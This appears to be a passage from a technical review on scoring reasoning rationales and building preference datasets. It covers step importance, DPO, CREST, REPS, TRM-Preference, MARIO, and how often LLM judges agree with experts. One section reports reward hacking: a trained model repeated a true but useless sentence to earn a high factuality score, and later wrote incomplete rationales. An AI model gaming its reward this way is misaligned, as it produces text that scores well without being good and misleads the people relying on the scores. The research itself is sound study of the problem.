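importance of step t = P(same answer | steps up to t) − P(same answer | steps before t)

In one solution to a geometry problem, the model writes two similar-looking remarks that it may have made a mistake. The probability doesn't change after the first. The second is about the coordinates of a particular point, where the model then finds a sign error, and the probability rises from about 52% to 94%.

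The readers in this study were language models. They estimated how important each step was, and the researchers checked whether they could pick out the steps that moved the probability by more than 0.1. Fewer than 2% of steps in the main test set did so. The models did better than guessing but fell far short of the best score possible given the noise in the measurements. Training a model for the task helped mainly on solutions with wrong answers. Of the 0.5% of steps that such a model rated most important, 55% to 60% really were important in wrong solutions, but only 8% to 16% in right ones. Du and colleagues suggest that obvious mistakes are easier to spot than the steps that lead to a correct answer. In wrong solutions, the important step is also often the one that states the answer, which is easy to recognise.

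If a model would solve a problem from any starting point, every step has an importance of about zero in this sense, even a calculation that is logically necessary to the proof. A reader who marks that calculation as essential is right that the argument depends on it, but wrong if they mean that the model needed it to solve the problem.

### Why a preference metric need not serve the other targets

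Between them, the studies examine whether people like a text, whether it helps them check an answer, whether someone can learn from it, and whether it is faithful. They measure liking in different ways, and people choose between two texts for the same question in only one study.

| Study | Measure of liking | Other target |
|---|---|---|
| Lim and colleagues | Favourite of six formats | Checking: locating planted errors |
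| Palod and colleagues | "Helpful" ratings | Checking: accepting right and wrong answers |
| Joshi and colleagues | None | Learning: answering the original and new questions |
| Balepur and colleagues | Choice between two plans | Learning: solving the problem with a plan |
| Bhambri and colleagues | Interpretability ratings | Learning: accuracy of models trained on the text |
| Levy and colleagues | None | Faithfulness: influence on later steps |
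| Du and colleagues | None | Faithfulness: influence on the final answer |

A short calculation gives the consequence for a metric trained to predict preferences. Suppose it picks the preferred text in a share a of pairs, and the preferred text is the more helpful one in a share h. With no ties, the metric disagrees with people on 1 − a of the pairs, so its agreement with helpfulness can differ from h by at most that amount:

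h − (1 − a) ≤ agreement with helpfulness ≤ h + (1 − a)

When h is 52%, as it is for the maths plans, a metric that predicts 90% of preferences will pick the more helpful text in 42% to 62% of pairs. A metric that predicts every preference will pick it in 52%. Better prediction of preferences narrows the range but leaves it centred on 52%.

If h were 95%, the same metric would be an excellent guide to helpfulness. Finding h requires an experiment, and its value may change with the task and the reader. When the task is checking, Lim and colleagues' answers about error-finding suggest that asking a more specific question could raise h.

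Faithfulness is also hard to judge because the text alone may not show how the model reached its answer. Suppose one model works out the price of twelve pens by writing rationale A, and another guesses $8 and then writes the same words to justify it. Raters who see only the text have no basis for preferring one to the other, and a metric computed only from the text must give both the same score. Telling them apart requires an experiment on the models, such as deleting a step or rerunning the solution from the middle.

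## How are quality scores used to build and filter preference datasets?

Developers use quality scores to choose a model's training data as well as to grade its outputs. The simplest method is to filter out low-scoring rationales and train the model to imitate the rest. Another method trains the model on preference pairs, each with a chosen and a rejected rationale for the same question. People can label the pairs, but a metric or an LLM judge can do it for a few cents per pair.

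### Direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains a model on such pairs. It compares the model with a reference model, usually a copy from before this stage of training, and gives each rationale y an implicit reward:

reward(y) = β × [log p(y) − log p_ref(y)]

Here p(y) is the probability that the model in training gives to the whole text, and p_ref(y) is the reference model's probability. The reward is positive if training has made the text more likely. The constant β controls how far the model can move from the reference. The loss for one pair is

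loss = −log [1 / (1 + exp(−(reward(chosen) − reward(rejected))))]

The part in square brackets is the Bradley-Terry probability from earlier, with rewards in place of ratings. Training lowers the loss by widening the gap between the two rewards.

Suppose the reference model in the pens example gives rationale A a log-probability of −20 and the longer rationale B −60 (all the numbers for the pens are again invented). The model being trained starts as a copy of the reference model, so both rewards are 0 and the loss is 0.69. Training then moves the log-probabilities to −18 and −63. With β at 0.1, the rewards are 0.2 and −0.3, and the loss falls to 0.47. The loss would fall just as far if the log-probabilities moved to −22 and −67, because it depends only on the difference between the rewards. DPO can therefore make both rationales less likely, as long as the log-probability of the rejected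 one falls further.

The need for pairs comes from the formula for the ideal model, which earns high rewards without moving too far from the reference:

p(y) = p_ref(y) × exp(reward(y) / β) / Z

Solving for the reward gives the first formula plus an extra term, β log Z. We can't compute Z because it is a sum over every text the model could write in reply to the question. But β log Z is the same for every reply to one question, so it cancels when we subtract one reply's reward from another's. If we have only a single rationale with a score of 0.8, there is no second reward to subtract, so the term remains.

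The loss also does not depend on the size of the score difference. A pair with scores of 0.90 and 0.20 gets the same labels as a pair with 0.51 and 0.50, so whoever builds the dataset has to decide which differences are large enough to count as a preference.

### From scores to pairs

Developers generally have a model write several rationales for each question, score them, and pair high-scoring rationales with low-scoring ones. Suppose four rationales score 0.90, 0.72, 0.70 and 0.35, which makes six possible pairs. If the developer requires a gap of at least 0.10, they drop the pair with 0.72 and 0.70 and keep the other five.

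Small gaps between scores are often noise. If the random error in each score has a standard deviation of 0.1, and one rationale is really 0.05 better than another, the scores will put them in the wrong order about 36% of the time. For a real difference of 0.30, that falls to about 2%.

In ROSCOE's validation, the scale of the scores varied between datasets. Pairing rationales for the same question avoids this problem, but requiring a fixed minimum score gap partly reintroduces it, because a gap of 0.10 may be large for one kind of question and trivial for another.

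Some researchers deliberately keep pairs with small score gaps. In *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization*, Mohsin, Umer and Fox (2026) had a model solve each of 450 mathematics problems in eight ways, such as working step by step or backwards. An LLM judge scored every solution from 0 to 1. Of the 28 possible pairs per problem, the researchers used only the seven that compare the best solution with each of the others. They argue that the remaining pairs would mostly teach the model to rank inferior approaches.

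They then built a second set of pairs to teach the model to carry out a given approach well. The model rewrote its low-scoring solutions, and most pairs match a rewrite with an original that uses the same approach. About 45% of these pairs have a score gap of at least 0.30, and 25% have a gap below 0.15, which the researchers include to teach subtle differences. They kept a rewrite only if the judge scored it higher than before, and they allowed up to five rounds of rewriting, so noise in the scores alone would let through some rewrites that are no better. Pairs with the smallest gaps are the most likely to include these rewrites.

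### How weights change the label

Combining several attributes into one score requires weights, which can determine which rationale the model learns to write. Suppose a judge scores the answers about the pens like this:

| Rationale | Correctness | Completeness | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.30 |

The next table applies three sets of weights and drops pairs with a gap below 0.10.

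| Weight on correctness | Weight on completeness | Weight on conciseness | A's total | B's total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.42 | A chosen |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.66 | Pair dropped |
| 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.72 | B chosen |

A leads by 0.60 on both correctness and conciseness, while B leads by 0.50 on completeness. B therefore scores higher overall only when completeness has more than about 55% of the weight.

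A scoring mistake can change the label under more ordinary weights. With weights of 0.5 for correctness, 0.4 for completeness and 0.1 for conciseness, A scores 0.70 and B scores 0.54. If the judge misses the false price and gives B 0.90 for correctness, B's total rises to 0.84 and B becomes the chosen rationale, even though correctness has half the weight.

Mohsin and colleagues let a small judge model, Qwen 2.5 7B, set the weights for correctness, efficiency and coherence separately for each problem. It consistently gave correctness the most weight, and its total scores correlated at 0.85 with whether the answer was right. The researchers didn't want correctness to have all the weight, because the score would then only separate right answers from wrong ones and couldn't rank two right answers. Because the weights vary between problems, two pairs with identical attribute scores can get opposite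 labels.

### Scoring by follow-up questions: CREST

Another way to score a rationale is to test whether it leads a model to consistent answers. *Self-Training Meets Consistency* (Lee, Sakaguchi and Bak, 2024) does this for multiple-choice questions with a method called CREST. A model writes 16 rationales for each question and answers it using each one. It then rereads each rationale and answers a follow-up question for each option on whether that option is correct. Each rationale gets one score for whether the original answer was right and another for the number of follow-up questions answered correctly.

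One question asks what you need to connect to in order to share files (the right answer is "computer network"). A rationale with only two of the five follow-ups correct says that wires let you connect to a network and share files, so "wires" still seems like a reasonable answer. A rationale with all five correct describes four of the five options and ends by naming the answer.

The second score can separate many rationales that the first can't. On ReClor, a set of logical reasoning questions from graduate admission exams, Llama 3 8B wrote about 34,500 rationales that led to the right answer. Only 25% of them also led to right answers on all four follow-ups.

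However, the follow-ups don't directly test reasoning quality. A rationale with a plainly stated conclusion makes every follow-up easy, whether or not the argument is sound. One rationale for the file-sharing question scored four out of five, although it defines a computer network, asserts the answer and then repeats the definition as its conclusion. If the pens question had options of $6, $8 and $24, B would probably score very well, since the answer $8 appears in it twice. Joshi and colleagues' follow-up questions were a harder test because some required similar reasoning about a new case.

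CREST uses the scores twice. First, it trains the model to imitate rationales that led to the right answer and to enough correct follow-ups. It then applies DPO to a mixture of two sets of pairs:

- In one set, the chosen rationale led to the right answer and the rejected one to a wrong answer.
- In the other, both led to the right answer, but the chosen one led to more correct follow-ups.

The second set has to exclude rationales for wrong answers because they can score well on the follow-ups. Suppose a rationale about file sharing argues for the wrong answer, "wires", and the model consistently accepts that option and rejects the other four. The rationale scores three out of five on the follow-ups, more than the right-answer rationale that left "wires" looking reasonable. About 60% of the wrong-answer rationales in that dataset scored exactly three.

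The setting λ is the share of pairs that come from the second set. If λ is 0.4, a dataset of 10,000 pairs has 4,000 from the second set and 6,000 from the first. On ReClor, a higher λ improved accuracy on the hard test questions but reduced it on the easy ones, which contain biases that a model can exploit. Overall accuracy peaked at a λ of 0.6.

Lee and colleagues also had GPT-4o rate rationales for 100 questions from 1 to 5. Using only the first set of pairs raised the rating for logical correctness from 3.28 to 3.41 but lowered robustness, which covers contradictions and overlooked cases, from 2.92 to 2.81. With the mixture, correctness rose to 3.51 and robustness to 2.95. The differences are small for 100 questions, but they fit the idea that pairs based only on the answer can fail to account for the reasoning.

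### Choosing by tournament: REPS

CREST begins by separating right answers from wrong ones, but a model can get a right answer by luck. *Rationale-Aware Answer Verification by Pairwise Self-Evaluation* (Kawabata and Sugawara, 2024) measured how often this happens with Llama-2 7B, an old and weak model, on the yes-or-no questions in StrategyQA. The model answered 59% of the questions correctly, but GPT-4, given the relevant facts, judged only 19% of the rationales behind those right answers to be valid. GPT-4's judgments agreed reasonably well with the researchers' on 100 rationales (a Cohen's kappa of 0.62).

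Guessing explains much of this. If the model knows some answers and guesses the rest with even odds, it must know 18% to score 59%, so about 70% of its right answers are lucky guesses. That percentage would be smaller for a stronger model or for questions with more possible answers.

Kawabata and Sugawara wanted to train a verifier, a model that picks the best of several candidate solutions. Developers usually label a solution as good if its answer is right, which here would mostly teach the verifier to accept bad reasoning. Their method, REPS, picks a better example for each question by running a tournament:

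1. The model writes solutions until eight have the right answer.
2. The same model compares the rationales two at a time and picks the one that is more factual and logical. It makes five comparisons per match, alternating which rationale comes first, and the majority decides.
3. The four winners meet in a second round, and the two remaining rationales meet in a final.

The tournament's overall winner becomes a positive example for the verifier, and solutions with wrong answers are the negative examples. REPS therefore uses pairwise comparisons to filter data and doesn't train on the pairs. Developers could use the same tournament to find the chosen rationale for DPO.

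The researchers tested each verifier by having it choose among five solutions. One had a valid rationale, two had the right answer but a flawed rationale, and two had a wrong answer. Random guessing would pick the valid one 20% of the time.

| Training examples selected by | ARC-Challenge | DROP | StrategyQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer only | 38.9% | 36.0% | 30.1% |
| Scoring each rationale separately | 45.0% | 40.7% | 30.4% |
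| REPS tournament | 53.1% | 40.9% | 39.0% |

On StrategyQA and ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the tournament selected much better training examples than separate scores did. On DROP the two methods were about equal. The verifiers' ability to pick right answers rose by only 0.2 to 2.4 points. GPT-4 decided which rationales in this test were valid, but the researchers also compared 100 pairs of selected rationales by hand and favoured the REPS verifier's selection 60% to 63% of the time, depending on the dataset.

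When Kawabata and Sugawara lengthened the tournament by adding candidates or by making more comparisons per match, the verifiers became worse at finding valid rationales, and the selected rationales became longer. They suggest that the model has a slight bias toward longer text and that repeated comparisons amplify it.

A simple calculation supports this explanation. Suppose eight rationales are equally good, but the model picks the longer one in 60% of comparisons. With five comparisons per match, the longer rationale wins the match 68% of the time. The longest of the eight must win three matches, so it wins the tournament 32% of the time, compared with 12.5% if length made no difference. With 21 comparisons per match, it wins the tournament 56% of the time. More comparisons reduce the effect of random mistakes but increase the effect of a consistent bias. Kawabata and Sugawara recommend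 using separate data to choose the tournament size.

Alternating the order doesn't fully remove position bias either. With five comparisons, one rationale comes first three times, so a model that always picked the first one would make that rationale the overall winner.

### Comparing reasoning traces as graphs: TRM-Preference

The methods so far use short rationales. Long reasoning traces are harder to compare from beginning to end because they contain abandoned attempts. In *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) turned each trace into a graph before comparing it. They used this method to build TRM-Preference, a dataset of 103,000 training pairs.

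The researchers started with 64,000 problems in mathematics and science. Seven open models wrote four traces for each problem, and only traces that reached the right answer were kept. The researchers split these into steps and used DeepSeek-V3.2, a large language model, to label which earlier steps each new step continued from. The resulting graph branches where a trace switches to an alternative and merges where it combines two lines of reasoning.

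DeepSeek-V3.2 then compared pairs of traces on four criteria:

| Criterion | What counts against a trace | What the judge reads |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency of the structure | Reopening finished branches, needless rechecking | A summary of every part of the graph |
| Effectiveness of the structure | Abrupt changes of topic, illogical shortcuts | The same summary |
| Efficiency of the steps | Repetition, filler, hedging | The steps that lead to the final answer |
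| Effectiveness of the steps | Contradictions, wrong arithmetic, unsupported claims | The same steps |

This partly solves the problem that abandoned attempts cause for step scores. If a trace about the pens first tries to find the price of one pen, gives up and then counts groups of three, the abandoned attempt appears in the summary but not among the steps that lead to the answer. A mistake in that attempt therefore can't lower the judgement of those steps the way it would under the minimum rule.

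DeepSeek-V3.2 finally combined the four verdicts into an overall preference, using its own weighting of the criteria rather than fixed weights. The researchers repeated every comparison with the traces in both orders and kept a pair only if the verdicts agreed and were not a tie. About 130,000 comparisons produced the 103,000 training pairs and roughly 1,500 more for validation. The process cost about $5,000, or five cents per training pair.

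The researchers then trained a reward model on the pairs, starting from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The reward model takes a trace and returns one number. It was trained with the Bradley-Terry part of the DPO loss, using this number as the reward. The next table shows how often the reward model and three other evaluators agreed with the labels on 1,497 validation pairs.

| Evaluator | Agreement, counting ties as errors | Pairs agreed | Pairs disagreed | Ties |
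|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 46.3% | 693 | 804 | none |
| ReasonFlux-PRM-7B | 62.5% | 935 | 562 | none |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 without graphs | 78.6% | 1,176 | 89 | 232 |
| Trained reward model | 88.6% | 1,326 | 171 | none |

DeepSeek-V3.2, not people, produced these labels. The trained reward model learned from 103,000 labels made the same way, so its 88.6% score mainly measures how well it imitates that procedure. The first two evaluators are process reward models trained for other purposes. ReasonFlux-PRM-7B focuses on individual steps and the links between neighbouring ones, and the paper suggests this is why it captures only part of the preference.

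The result for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which Zhang and colleagues describe as close to random, is a little below 50%, a larger gap than chance would usually produce with this many pairs. This doesn't mean that the model is bad at checking mathematics, because every trace in the test has the right answer and the labels also depend on organisation and economy, which the model was not built to judge.

The agreement in the third row depends heavily on how we count ties. DeepSeek-V3.2 called 232 pairs a tie when it read the plain traces. Its agreement rises to 86.3% with half credit for ties, almost as high as the trained reward model's, and to 93% without the tied pairs. The researchers take the 93% as a sign that the labels are reliable, but it measures DeepSeek-V3.2's agreement with its own earlier judgements, so it can't reveal a bias that affects both sets of judgements.

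### Do people agree with the labels?

Zhang and colleagues also ran a separate reliability check, described in an appendix, in which three human experts and three other language models judged 400 of the pairs, with ties allowed. When the experts named a winner, they agreed with the label 90.0% of the time. The figures were 93.0% for GPT-5.4, 89.8% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 86.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

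This is good evidence that DeepSeek-V3.2's labels reflect more than its own preferences, but the 90% excludes pairs that the experts called a tie, and the paper doesn't give the number of ties. If the experts had called a fifth of the pairs a tie, they would have confirmed only 72% of the labels. The dataset also contains only pairs on which DeepSeek-V3.2 was consistent, which are probably easier to judge than average. The paper doesn't report how often the three experts agreed with one another.

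We can use the two figures to estimate how often the trained reward model's choices would match the experts'. The model's choices differ from the labels on 11.4% of pairs, and the experts' choices differ from them on 10%. If both figures hold for the same set of pairs, the model's choices must match the experts' on at least 78.6% of them. If the model's errors are also unrelated to the experts' disagreements with the labels, the match rate is about 81%. That would be high for this field, but the estimate applies only to pairs with a clear winner.

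The check was also about the quality of the reasoning, not about which trace the experts would rather read.

### Filtering data without pairs

Researchers have also used ReasonEval and CaSE, the two step-scoring methods described earlier, to filter solutions. In both cases they trained models to imitate the selected solutions and did not make preference pairs.

Xia and colleagues took 10,000 solutions that GPT-3.5-turbo had written to competition problems. They removed those with a ReasonEval validity score below 0.5 or a redundancy score above 0.15, which left 56.7%. A Mistral-7B model trained on the remaining solutions answered 22.0% of test problems correctly, compared with 22.2% when trained on all the data and 20.0% when trained on random subsets of the same size as the filtered set. The filter therefore removed almost half the data with little loss of accuracy.

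The trained model's solutions also scored better on validity (67.8 compared with 65.2) and redundancy (22.5 compared with 27.4, where lower is better). But ReasonEval was used both to filter the training data and to produce these scores. Training on text that scores well on a metric should produce more text that does, so an independent measure would be more convincing. Average solution length, which doesn't depend on ReasonEval, fell only from 723 tokens to 701.

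Do and colleagues tried two kinds of filter. The first took an existing set of 1,000 examples and removed the steps that CaSE scored as irrelevant or incoherent. The second selected 1,000 solutions in which every step passed, from a pool of 159,000. They compared this second set with s1K, a set of 1,000 examples that other researchers had picked from the same pool for difficulty, diversity and quality.

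Both filters improved accuracy, especially selecting whole solutions. Deleting steps is risky because a later step may rely on a deleted one. For the largest model, with 32 billion parameters, selecting whole solutions raised accuracy from 30.0% to 36.7%. These figures appear to come from the 2024 AIME, a competition exam with 30 questions, so the gain is only two questions. CaSE's scores for the model's coherence and relevance also rose, but these scores are circular in the same way as ReasonEval's.

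### Holding the answer fixed

TRM-Preference and CREST's second set of pairs use only traces with right answers. In early tests, Zhang and colleagues found that including wrong answers made the judge's labels inconsistent. One trace might reason well but get the answer wrong because of a small slip, while another reaches the right answer by an invalid shortcut, and judges could reasonably disagree about which is better. When both answers are right, the judge has to compare the reasoning.

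When answers are easy to check, a reward model also needs to learn less about wrong ones, because a separate check can reject them before the reward model ranks the remaining solutions. If every pair matched a right answer with a wrong one, the reward model might learn to recognise right answers and little else.

Each pair in TRM-Preference needs two traces with the right answer, so the dataset has few examples of good reasoning on the problems that models find hardest. Each problem had 28 traces. If each trace has a 10% chance of being right, the chance of getting at least two right is 78%. If each has a 1% chance, this falls to 3%.

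It also has no examples of a well-organised argument for a wrong answer, so a reward model trained on it might give such an argument a high score. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that this isn't a serious problem in mathematics. They had Qwen3-8B solve the 2024 AIME and used their reward model to pick one of 16 attempts at each question, which raised accuracy from 44.7% to 64.0%. Evidently, traces with right answers also tended to be better organised. But Zhang and colleagues compared their reward model only with other reward models, not with taking the most common of the 16 answers.

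The method also requires questions with checkable answers, which rules out most advice, interpretation and open-ended argument. And holding the answer fixed doesn't guarantee that the steps are right. Rationale B would pass the filter and could become either the chosen or the rejected example, depending on whether the judge notices its false price.

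## Does training on quality scores produce rationales that people prefer?

Training on scored rationales may help a model answer more questions correctly or write rationales that people like better, but one doesn't imply the other. In Bhambri and colleagues' study, training on DeepSeek R1 traces usually produced the most accurate models, but readers found those traces the hardest to follow. Most studies measure only accuracy, because checking answers is much cheaper than asking people to compare rationales.

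### Accuracy after training on pairs with large gaps

Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing the Delta*, asked which differences between chosen and rejected reasoning traces make a model more accurate. They used two sizes of s1, a family of open reasoning models, to solve 16,500 mathematics problems. The chosen traces came from the 32-billion-parameter model and the rejected traces from the 3-billion-parameter model. A separate language model, GPT-OSS-120b, rated the traces from 1 to 5 on five attributes based on Lee and Hockenmaier's criteria: factuality, computational precision, step coherence, strategy coherence (whether the overall plan suits the problem) and signal-to-noise (whether the trace avoids redundancy and digressions).

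For each attribute, the researchers picked the 1,000, 2,500 and 5,000 pairs with the largest gaps between the chosen and rejected traces, and used DPO to train Nemotron-8B, another open model, on each subset. Training on only 1,000 pairs raised accuracy by up to 2.0 points on easier mathematics, 2.3 points on harder mathematics and 0.8 points on science questions. With 5,000 pairs, accuracy on the harder mathematics came within 0.65 points of the 60% achieved with the full set. Step coherence was the most reliable attribute for selecting pairs, giving the best or nearly the best results in most tests.

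This is weaker evidence for quality scores than it seems, because the paper doesn't compare the subsets with 5,000 pairs picked at random. DPO may not need more than 5,000 pairs of any kind. When Xia and colleagues filtered data with ReasonEval, they did include random subsets, and the filtered data did better than those.

The advantage of step coherence is also hard to separate from that of strategy coherence. The 1,000-pair subsets selected using the two attributes overlapped by 87.1%, compared with about 6% expected from random selection. The rubric for step coherence also penalises invalid transformations and unexplained numbers, so it partly measures step correctness. Rationale B would probably lose points under this rubric for its price of "exactly $0.67".

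The researchers used a different set of pairs to test how much right answers matter. Nemotron-4B generated both traces in each pair for 3,500 problems, and the researchers trained Nemotron-8B on each of the four combinations of right and wrong answers. Its average accuracy on mathematics rose from about 71.1% to 73.0% when the chosen answer was right and the rejected one wrong, and to 71.9% when both were wrong. The other two combinations gave results between these, even when the chosen answer was wrong and the rejected one right.

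Lee and colleagues conclude that much of what the model learns comes from the quality of the reasoning rather than the answer. But traces with right answers usually contain better reasoning too. Pairs that reward the wrong answer should therefore mostly reward worse reasoning, yet training on them also helped. Quality scores for these pairs would show whether the wrong-answer traces had better reasoning, but the paper doesn't report them. Part of the gain may also come from keeping the best-performing of several versions saved during each training run, which can add a fraction of a point by chance if the researchers judged performance on the benchmarks used for the reported results.

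Another result supports the idea that a model can learn from the contrast between two traces even when neither is very good. Training Nemotron-8B to imitate traces from a 7-billion-parameter version of s1 made it less accurate, but applying DPO to pairs of those traces and traces from the 3-billion-parameter version made it more accurate. The gain was about as large as the gain from pairs of R1 traces sorted by whether the answer was right.

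The study measured accuracy. It included no human ratings of the traces or human comparisons of the trained models' rationales, so its results don't show whether people prefer those rationales.

### Training on automatic rewards and then asking people

Ramnath, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring Self-Rationalizers with Multi-Reward Distillation*, asked people which rationales they preferred. They trained T5-Large (only 0.7 billion parameters) to write a short rationale and then answer a multiple-choice question. They first trained the model to imitate rationales from GPT-3, then trained it further with their method, MARIO, which uses four automatic rewards.

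The plausibility reward came from VERA, a model trained to judge whether commonsense statements are true. The consistency reward measured how much the rationale helped a small reference model find the right answer:

consistency = p(right answer | question and rationale) − p(right answer | question)

The diversity reward penalised repetition. It was the product of the shares of two-word, three-word and four-word sequences in the rationale that were unique. The fourth reward was 1 if the model's answer was right and 0 if wrong.

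MARIO has the model write new rationales, scores them and sorts the scores for each quality attribute into five bins. It then trains the model on the rationales labeled with their bins, so the model learns what high-scoring and low-scoring text looks like. At test time, the model receives the labels for the top bins and writes a rationale to match them.

For each question, three crowdworkers compared MARIO's rationale with one from the baseline, a T5-Large trained only to imitate GPT-3. They could choose either rationale, both or neither. The table gives the change in score from the baseline to MARIO and the share of questions on which most raters chose only MARIO's rationale. The scores are for the version of MARIO that did best on each dataset.

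| Dataset | Accuracy | Plausibility | Consistency | Preferred only MARIO's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA | 57.6% → 65.1% | 0.33 → 0.39 | −0.02 → 0.04 | 83.2% |
| QuaRel | 77.0% → 79.9% | 0.71 → 0.77 | 0.18 → 0.19 | 75.3% |
| OpenBookQA | 63.7% → 66.1% | 0.53 → 0.55 | 0.05 → 0.09 | 71.5% |
| NumerSense | 46.2% → 55.3% | 0.60 → 0.63 | 0.17 → 0.23 | 67.4% |
| QASC | 58.6% → 60.2% | 0.44 → 0.47 | 0.19 → 0.19 | 66.6% |

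On all five datasets, people clearly preferred the rationales from MARIO, the model trained on rewards. However, MARIO was also more accurate than the baseline, so some raters may have chosen whichever rationale led to the right answer. For example, on a NumerSense question about the maximum number of legs people have, the baseline's rationale gives four and MARIO's gives two, so a rater could choose between them without judging the reasoning.

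A second comparison mostly removes this problem. On OpenBookQA, the researchers compared MARIO with a model trained only on rationales that led to right answers. The two models were almost equally accurate (66.1% and 65.9%), but most raters preferred MARIO's rationale on 69.7% of questions, preferred the other model's on 22.9%, and accepted both on 7.5%. This is the best evidence here that training on quality rewards can produce rationales people prefer, beyond any gain from training on right answers.

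Oddly, the two models had nearly identical automatic scores. Both averaged 0.55 for plausibility and 0.99 for diversity. For consistency, MARIO averaged 0.09 and the other model averaged 0.08.

People's own ratings of the attributes don't fully explain their preference either. MARIO led by 47 points in overall preference but by only 17 in plausibility and 11 in consistency. The raters may have liked something that none of the rewards measured directly, or the averages may hide differences on individual questions. The rewards seem to have worked better for training the model than for predicting which model people would prefer.

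These results are also old, and the rationales being compared were poor. For a question about what people can use to navigate, the baseline wrote a list that repeated the word "compass" dozens of times, and MARIO wrote that people can navigate with the tiny hairs on their skin. Choosing between rationales like these is unlike choosing between two competent rationales from a current model.

### High scores for poor rationales

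Training on a reward can produce text that scores well without being good, which researchers call reward hacking. Ramnath and colleagues encountered this problem when they tried to reward factuality on StrategyQA. They asked a larger model, FLAN-T5-XXL, whether each rationale was factually correct and used the probability of "yes" as the reward.

The trained model began to repeat itself. Asked whether a snow leopard can swim, it wrote "The snow leopard is a cat" twice. The statement is true, so it earns a high factuality score, but it doesn't help answer the question.

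The diversity reward would penalise this rationale. It has 12 words, which make 11 two-word sequences, 10 three-word sequences and 9 four-word sequences. Six of each are unique, so

diversity = 6/11 × 6/10 × 6/9 ≈ 0.22

When the researchers combined the two rewards, the model wrote incomplete rationales instead. When asked whether someone on Venus would be unlikely to get hypothermia, it only defined hypothermia. This may be because a single short fact can score close to the maximum on both rewards. For example, writing the snow leopard sentence only once would raise its diversity from 0.22 to 1 and leave it just as true.

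Rewarding completeness might have prevented this, but Ramnath and colleagues knew of no reliable way to reward it automatically without a reference rationale. Completeness was one of the attributes that Li and colleagues linked most consistently to people's votes.

### Newer studies rarely ask people to choose

Studies from 2025 and 2026 in which people compare rationales from before and after training on quality scores are hard to find. The closest is *The Answer Lies Within* (2025), in which people used a rubric to score explanations of whether a sentence expresses a given relationship. Models trained with an automatic reward for their explanations scored higher than untrained models and models rewarded only for accuracy. With one model and dataset, the total score rose from 24 to 29 for explanations of false positives and from 16 to 26 for explanations of false negatives. Each total covers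 only ten explanations. The raters also scored each explanation individually, so the study doesn't show which ones people would have chosen.

Other researchers check the results mainly with language models or a few examples. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) used GPT-4o-mini to grade traces after training. Adding rewards for the reasoning made concrete steps and calculations more common but the language less varied. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) studied models that judge other models' answers. In its case studies, training only on the final verdict made the judges' rationales worse, and adding a reward for the rationale prevented this. The paper compares the rationales with checklists written by experts, not with readers' choices.

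In *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (October 2026), Shu, Guo and colleagues trained Qwen 3.6 to write short lists of cues that help people decide whether a person or an AI wrote a Reddit post. They randomly assigned 1,277 participants to judge posts with explanations from one of six models or with no explanation. The explanations were not step-by-step rationales, but the study is unusual because it trained the same model on several kinds of label and tested the results on people.

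| What participants saw | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| The post alone | 50.2% |
| Explanations trained on simulated decisions by a language model | 55.2% |
| Explanations trained on real people's decisions | 63.8% |

The last two methods differ only in who supplied the decisions. The language model, acting as a participant, was right 76.4% of the time, while people given the same explanations were right 51.3% of the time. Shu and colleagues suggest that the model could already recognise AI writing without much help from the explanations. If so, a score based on its decisions would overrate explanations that don't help people.

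The researchers also trained a model on 18,891 human choices between explanations. Participants who saw its explanations did no better than the 55.2% in the table, so training on what people prefer didn't produce the most useful explanations. This fits the earlier evidence that preference and usefulness can differ.

Given two explanations of the same post, the reward fitted to real decisions gave a higher score to the one that had led to more correct decisions only 64.1% of the time, with half credit when the two had done equally well. Training on this reward still helped people considerably. Part of the apparent inaccuracy comes from the small number of decisions per explanation (about four), but the result suggests that a reward can be useful even if it often ranks individual pairs wrongly.

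### How often a judge's labels match those of experts

*Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* directly measures how well automatic labels agree with expert judgments. Qwen3-235B, the judge that labelled the paper's training data, compared the same pairs of reasoning paths as three annotators, all postgraduate computer scientists. The judge agreed with individual annotators less (Cohen's kappa of 0.47 to 0.55) than the annotators agreed with each other (0.67 to 0.77).

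The judge matched the annotators' majority view on 62 of the 95 pairs that had one (65%). If the two kinds of tie count as one label, it matched on 64 (67%). The 90% figure for TRM-Preference isn't comparable because it excludes ties.

At 66% agreement, 3,400 of 10,000 labels would conflict with the experts' judgments. The 66% estimate comes from only 95 pairs, so the true number could plausibly range from about 2,500 to 4,400.

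A conflict doesn't always mean the judge chose the worse path. When both paths were right, the judge often chose the tidier one while the annotators called it a tie. When both were wrong, the judge tended to choose the path whose answer was numerically closer to the correct one, even if its reasoning was no better.

These two kinds of conflict affect training differently. Suppose each of 10,000 labels marks one rationale as better, and the experts would call 2,600 of the pairs a tie and reverse the label on 800. At the start of DPO, every pair has roughly equal influence, so the 800 wrong labels cancel out 800 of the 6,600 correct ones, leaving a net 5,800 that push the model towards the experts' choices. If the experts would reverse all 3,400, the net figure is 3,200. Training still moves in the right direction, which may be why imperfect labels can improve a model.

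This reasoning assumes that the conflicts are spread evenly. If they all occur among 4,000 pairs in which one rationale is much longer, the labels match the experts on all the remaining pairs but on only 15% of these 4,000. The model would then reliably learn the judge's length preference, and adding more labels from the same judge would not help.

The researchers tried to remove unreliable labels by having the judge compare each pair eight times. They kept a pair if at least five verdicts agreed, which left 85% of the pairs. The audited pairs came from the same pool of reasoning paths. The labels that passed this filter may match experts somewhat more often than 66%.

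The filter helped the smaller model more than the larger one. The researchers trained models to compare reasoning paths, then tested whether the models declined to answer unanswerable questions. When told they could decline, a 4-billion-parameter model scored 72.9 with the filter and 69.8 without it, while a 14-billion-parameter model scored 73.6 with it and 73.0 without it. But the filter can't remove a consistent bias, such as a preference for tidier reasoning paths.

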